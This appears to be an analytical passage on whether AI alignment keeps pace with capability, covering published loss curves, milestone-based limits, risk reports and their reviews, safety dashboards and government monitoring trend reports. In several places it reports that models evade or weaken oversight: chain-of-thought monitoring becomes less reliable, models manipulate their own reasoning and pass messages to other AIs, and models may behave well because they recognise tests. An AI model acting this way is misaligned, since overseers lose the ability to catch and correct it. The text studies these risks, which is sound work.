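Total harm rises under every combination, so the analysts can report that alignment has not kept pace with total exposure. They can't say whether harm per task rose. With a constant rate and unchanged severity, it rose only if tasks became more than twice as long, so better records of task length would be the most useful evidence for settling the question.

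The same approach works for the weights within each index, but the result depends on the range of weights that analysts consider plausible. *BenchScope* (2026) tested a ranking of more than 4,500 models by choosing the benchmark weights at random. When the weights stayed close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of trials. When they could vary freely, it changed in 38%, and 23 models reached first place. With even more extreme weights, it changed in 63%. As with alternative scales, analysts should therefore choose the range before they see the results.

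## How developers and evaluators report relative progress

Most published measures of AI progress cover only capability. To show whether alignment is keeping up, a report would have to track both alignment and capability over time, using the same tests or linking new tests to old ones. It should also state its uncertainty, include unreleased models and come from someone other than the developer. None of the main reports published by early December 2026 does all of this.

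Unreleased models matter because companies use them internally first, sometimes for AI research. A series that covers only public models therefore lags behind the most capable systems.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces the chart, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify doing so.

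Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year for more than three years, until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier pace and less than eight months at the later one.

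How long the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks Cotra and Denain should have treated it as the default explanation. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two lines together fall by about 0.19, or just under 0.05 a year. That is roughly twice the earlier pace, compared with seven times for the later line alone.

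The measurements have weaknesses too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small. The sample also contains only code, and Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else.

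Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. Unlike a chart against release dates, this would help distinguish gains due to better methods from those due to larger training runs.

### Limits tied to milestones

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At that level, a model would give the correct next piece of text an average probability (geometric mean) of about 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o. That probability does not show what the model could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart.

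Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes in full, developers could cross each limit on loss and other measurements only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

The proposal therefore pairs a continuous measure of capability with a list of milestones instead of an alignment index, which avoids having to find a common unit. But a milestone only records whether developers have achieved something, so its exact definition matters. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" could mean a monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts or one that catches 99.9%. A usable milestone would specify the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the models used in the test.

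A milestone that has been met can also stop holding later. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show chain-of-thought monitoring becoming steadily less reliable. One reason is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. The last reason creates a problem for limits based on loss, because the progress that brings a model to the next limit can weaken the monitor that justified crossing the previous one. Developers would have to test the monitor again at each limit.

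In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe, even if it is. If so, developers might never find a satisfactory milestone, or might settle for an easy one. Stein-Perlman also points out that research would continue during a pause, so a developer could make a large jump once the pause ended. He would rather cap computing power. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers agree on rules.

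### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own loss figures. Kaplan published them on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and that the lowest loss is that of the most capable system the company uses internally.

Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by setting up training or formatting the evaluation differently. A limit on loss could also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

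Kaplan supports the first point by comparing the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this measure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

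Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that pretraining has produced a strong model, but later training can make it much more capable. Consistent with this, Ivanov found in a regression that open-weight models improved about half as fast at a fixed loss as the best of them improved overall.

These comparisons are strong evidence that loss misses much of what the AECI measures, but not that the AECI is the better measure of everything that matters. The AECI's benchmarks are mostly internal, and if many of them reward long reasoning, they will favour o3 over GPT-4.5 even where GPT-4.5's broader knowledge would be more useful.

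Anthropic also raises the problem that developers could spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A cap on computing power, which Stein-Perlman prefers, has a similar weakness. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A cap at that level would not have held those models back. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a better basis for limits than computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

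### Can the two curves be compared?

Each company measured loss on its own code, so Kaplan says that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Even the slopes are not comparable if the two companies split text differently. If Anthropic's models divide a program into 25% more pieces than OpenAI's do, then for models that predict the whole program equally well, Anthropic's loss per piece will be a fifth lower, and every change in it will be a fifth smaller. Readers can still compare the proportion by which each curve has steepened, provided that each company keeps its method the same.

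Boaz Barak and others responded to Davidmanheim's objection about text splitting by saying that it was easy to adjust for. The adjustment converts loss per piece into loss per character:

loss per character = loss per piece × (number of pieces / number of characters).

Suppose two models read the same program of 1,000 characters. Model A splits it into 250 pieces with a loss of 0.80 each, and Model B splits it into 320 pieces with a loss of 0.65 each. Model B has the lower loss per piece. But its loss per character is 0.208, compared with 0.200 for Model A, so Model A predicts the program slightly better.

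The arithmetic is simple, but both companies would have to use the same text, and neither could have trained on it. An outside evaluator could keep the text secret and run the test on both companies' models. Developers could still manipulate their results. Stein-Perlman thinks they could easily raise a model's loss while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage its results on a particular dataset, but thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

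Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training (such as the ECI), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside companies and check the results. None of the three measures is an alignment index, since the evasion tests show what a model can do rather than how it behaves.

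Anthropic has also slowed down without using any index. Faisal reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A fixed delay is easy to check, but it gives safety work the same amount of time whether or not that is enough.

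### Anthropic's measures of its own pace

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three other measurements that companies could publish: how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents on a company's systems, and how the company allocates its computing power. It includes a first snapshot of each measurement at Anthropic.

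The oversight measure comes closest to alignment, but it concerns control, so better monitoring software could improve it even if the agents behaved worse.

Unlike the other measures, computing power has the same unit in every project. If companies reported how much they used for capability research and how much for alignment research, anyone could compare the growth of the two. However, this would only compare effort. If the computing power used for alignment research doubled but produced no useful results, the measured growth would still be 100%.

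A single snapshot gives no growth rate, so these measures will help judge pace only if Anthropic repeats them using the same definitions. The company expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, and it plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures.

### The risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment and the automation of AI research, and includes an unreleased system called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Among other things, Anthropic argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report's conclusions are about risk at one time, and terms like "low" and "very low" form only an ordinal scale.

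The argument about hidden misalignment shows how much judgement is involved. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each claim alone supports only the view that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they rest on separate evidence, but adds much less if all four could fail for the same reason, such as models behaving well because they recognise tests.

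METR reviewed the two subjects separately and under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. The review is therefore an independent opinion of Anthropic's argument, but the reviewers lacked the access to test the underlying evidence.

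METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for capabilities advancing at double the expected rate.

Disagreement over such a threshold is hard to avoid, because even METR's later estimate of the acceleration was consistent with rates well above and well below double. The threshold also depends on how fast capabilities would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

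### Dashboards, grades and annual surveys

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes capability and safety indices side by side on a dashboard introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The dashboard has two capability indices, one for text and one for images, each with five benchmarks. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover refusal of risky virology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence on difficult exam questions, lying under pressure, and two kinds of harmful conduct in text-based games.

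The dashboard's main strength is that the same organisation runs the same tests on every model. At its launch, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability indices but ninth on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and had the best Risk Index score, 33.6. These rankings do not need a common unit, and they show that the most capable model was not the safest. They do not measure pace, because a company can fall from first to ninth in safety even if its new model behaves better than its last one, when other companies' models improve more.

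Tracking the Risk Index over time would show changes in conduct, but some of its components also respond to capability. The overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 15% to 45%, the gap falls from 75 points to 45. If the index counts that gap directly, its average falls by 5 points, and the model looks safer even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. Two of the other tests, MACHIAVELLI and MASK, may raise the index as capability grows, since among older models, those that were more capable or used more training compute tended to do worse on them.

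The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 grades are based on company practices rather than model behavior, so a company could improve its grade by adopting a better safety policy even if its models behaved as before. Better-behaved models would not by themselves earn a better grade. Letter grades are also ordinal, so they rank companies without measuring how far apart they are.

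Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* is the latest edition of an annual survey of the whole AI field. A survey like this can compare trends in capability and safety testing, but it depends on data that other organisations publish. If companies report capability results more regularly than results on how models behave, the survey will have longer and more complete data series for capability, regardless of how alignment is progressing.

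### Repeated testing by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested frontier models since November 2023. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together the first two years of results. The report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, human influence, and safeguards against misuse, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). In a 2026 update, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster.

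AISI's newest trends report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), defines monitorability as the extent to which someone can catch an agent doing something undesirable. In its tests of models before release, AISI has tracked properties that make this possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

The table compares the main reports on the five questions.

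| Report | Capability and alignment over time? | Same or linked tests? | Uncertainty stated? | Unreleased models? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's loss curve | Capability only | Same code sample, but a change in how models split text | OpenAI admits the sample is small | Yes | No |
| Kaplan's loss curve and AECI scores | Capability only | The AECI links tests by fitting them together | Caveats about comparing companies | Yes | No |
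| Epoch AI's ECI | Capability only | Linked by fitting them together | 90% intervals | No | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Capability only | Partly, since METR has added tasks | 95% intervals | Sometimes | Yes |
| Anthropic's risk report | Both, but as verdicts on risk | Some thresholds have changed | In words, with a list of limitations | Yes | No, though METR reviewed parts |
| Center for AI Safety's dashboard | Both, mainly as rankings | Same tests for every model | No margins in the newsletter | No | Yes |
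| Taylor and colleagues' monitoring trends | Oversight only, but AISI also tracks capability | Same properties across models | No margins in the summary | Yes | Yes |

AISI comes closest to meeting all five conditions because it is an outside body that repeatedly tests both capability and oversight, including in models that are not yet public. But testing oversight is different from testing conduct, and the monitoring series only began after May 2026.

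### Measured trends and judgements

Claims that safety is falling behind capability rest on very different kinds of evidence. AISI's results on monitoring are a measured trend, and comparing them with capability results doesn't require a common unit, because one quantity is rising while the other is falling. If models can complete longer cyber tasks and are becoming harder to monitor, capability has risen relative to monitorability on any scale that preserves the order of the results.

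This suggests that oversight is weakening, which is a narrower claim than "alignment is falling behind", because an agent that is harder to catch may still behave well. The two trends also overlap. Pachocki attributes part of the decline in monitoring to models becoming smarter without written reasoning, so some of the same progress counts as both higher capability and weaker oversight.

Pachocki's report that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable also rests on measurements, though OpenAI made them on its own models. His broader concern, that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in intelligence, is a judgement about the future, as is his statement that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*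 notes that OpenAI published internal measurements alongside his essay, but no measurement could settle how much alignment is enough. The essay describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so his concern is not that alignment has stopped improving.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that capability progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk". This is AISI's own judgement and draws on three years of testing models and working with developers, so it deserves weight. But it compares models with developers' practices, and a developer could close that gap by changing its procedures without training its models any differently.

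The measured trends in conduct mostly point to improvement. Leike, using audits, and Petrova and Burden, using scenarios, found that newer models misbehaved less in 2025, while OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 gave mixed results. These results don't show whether alignment is keeping up with capability, because they measure conduct but not how much it needed to improve as capability grew.

Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Good conduct in unfamiliar situations is among the hardest things to measure, so training may improve it slowly, and tests of conduct may not show how slowly.
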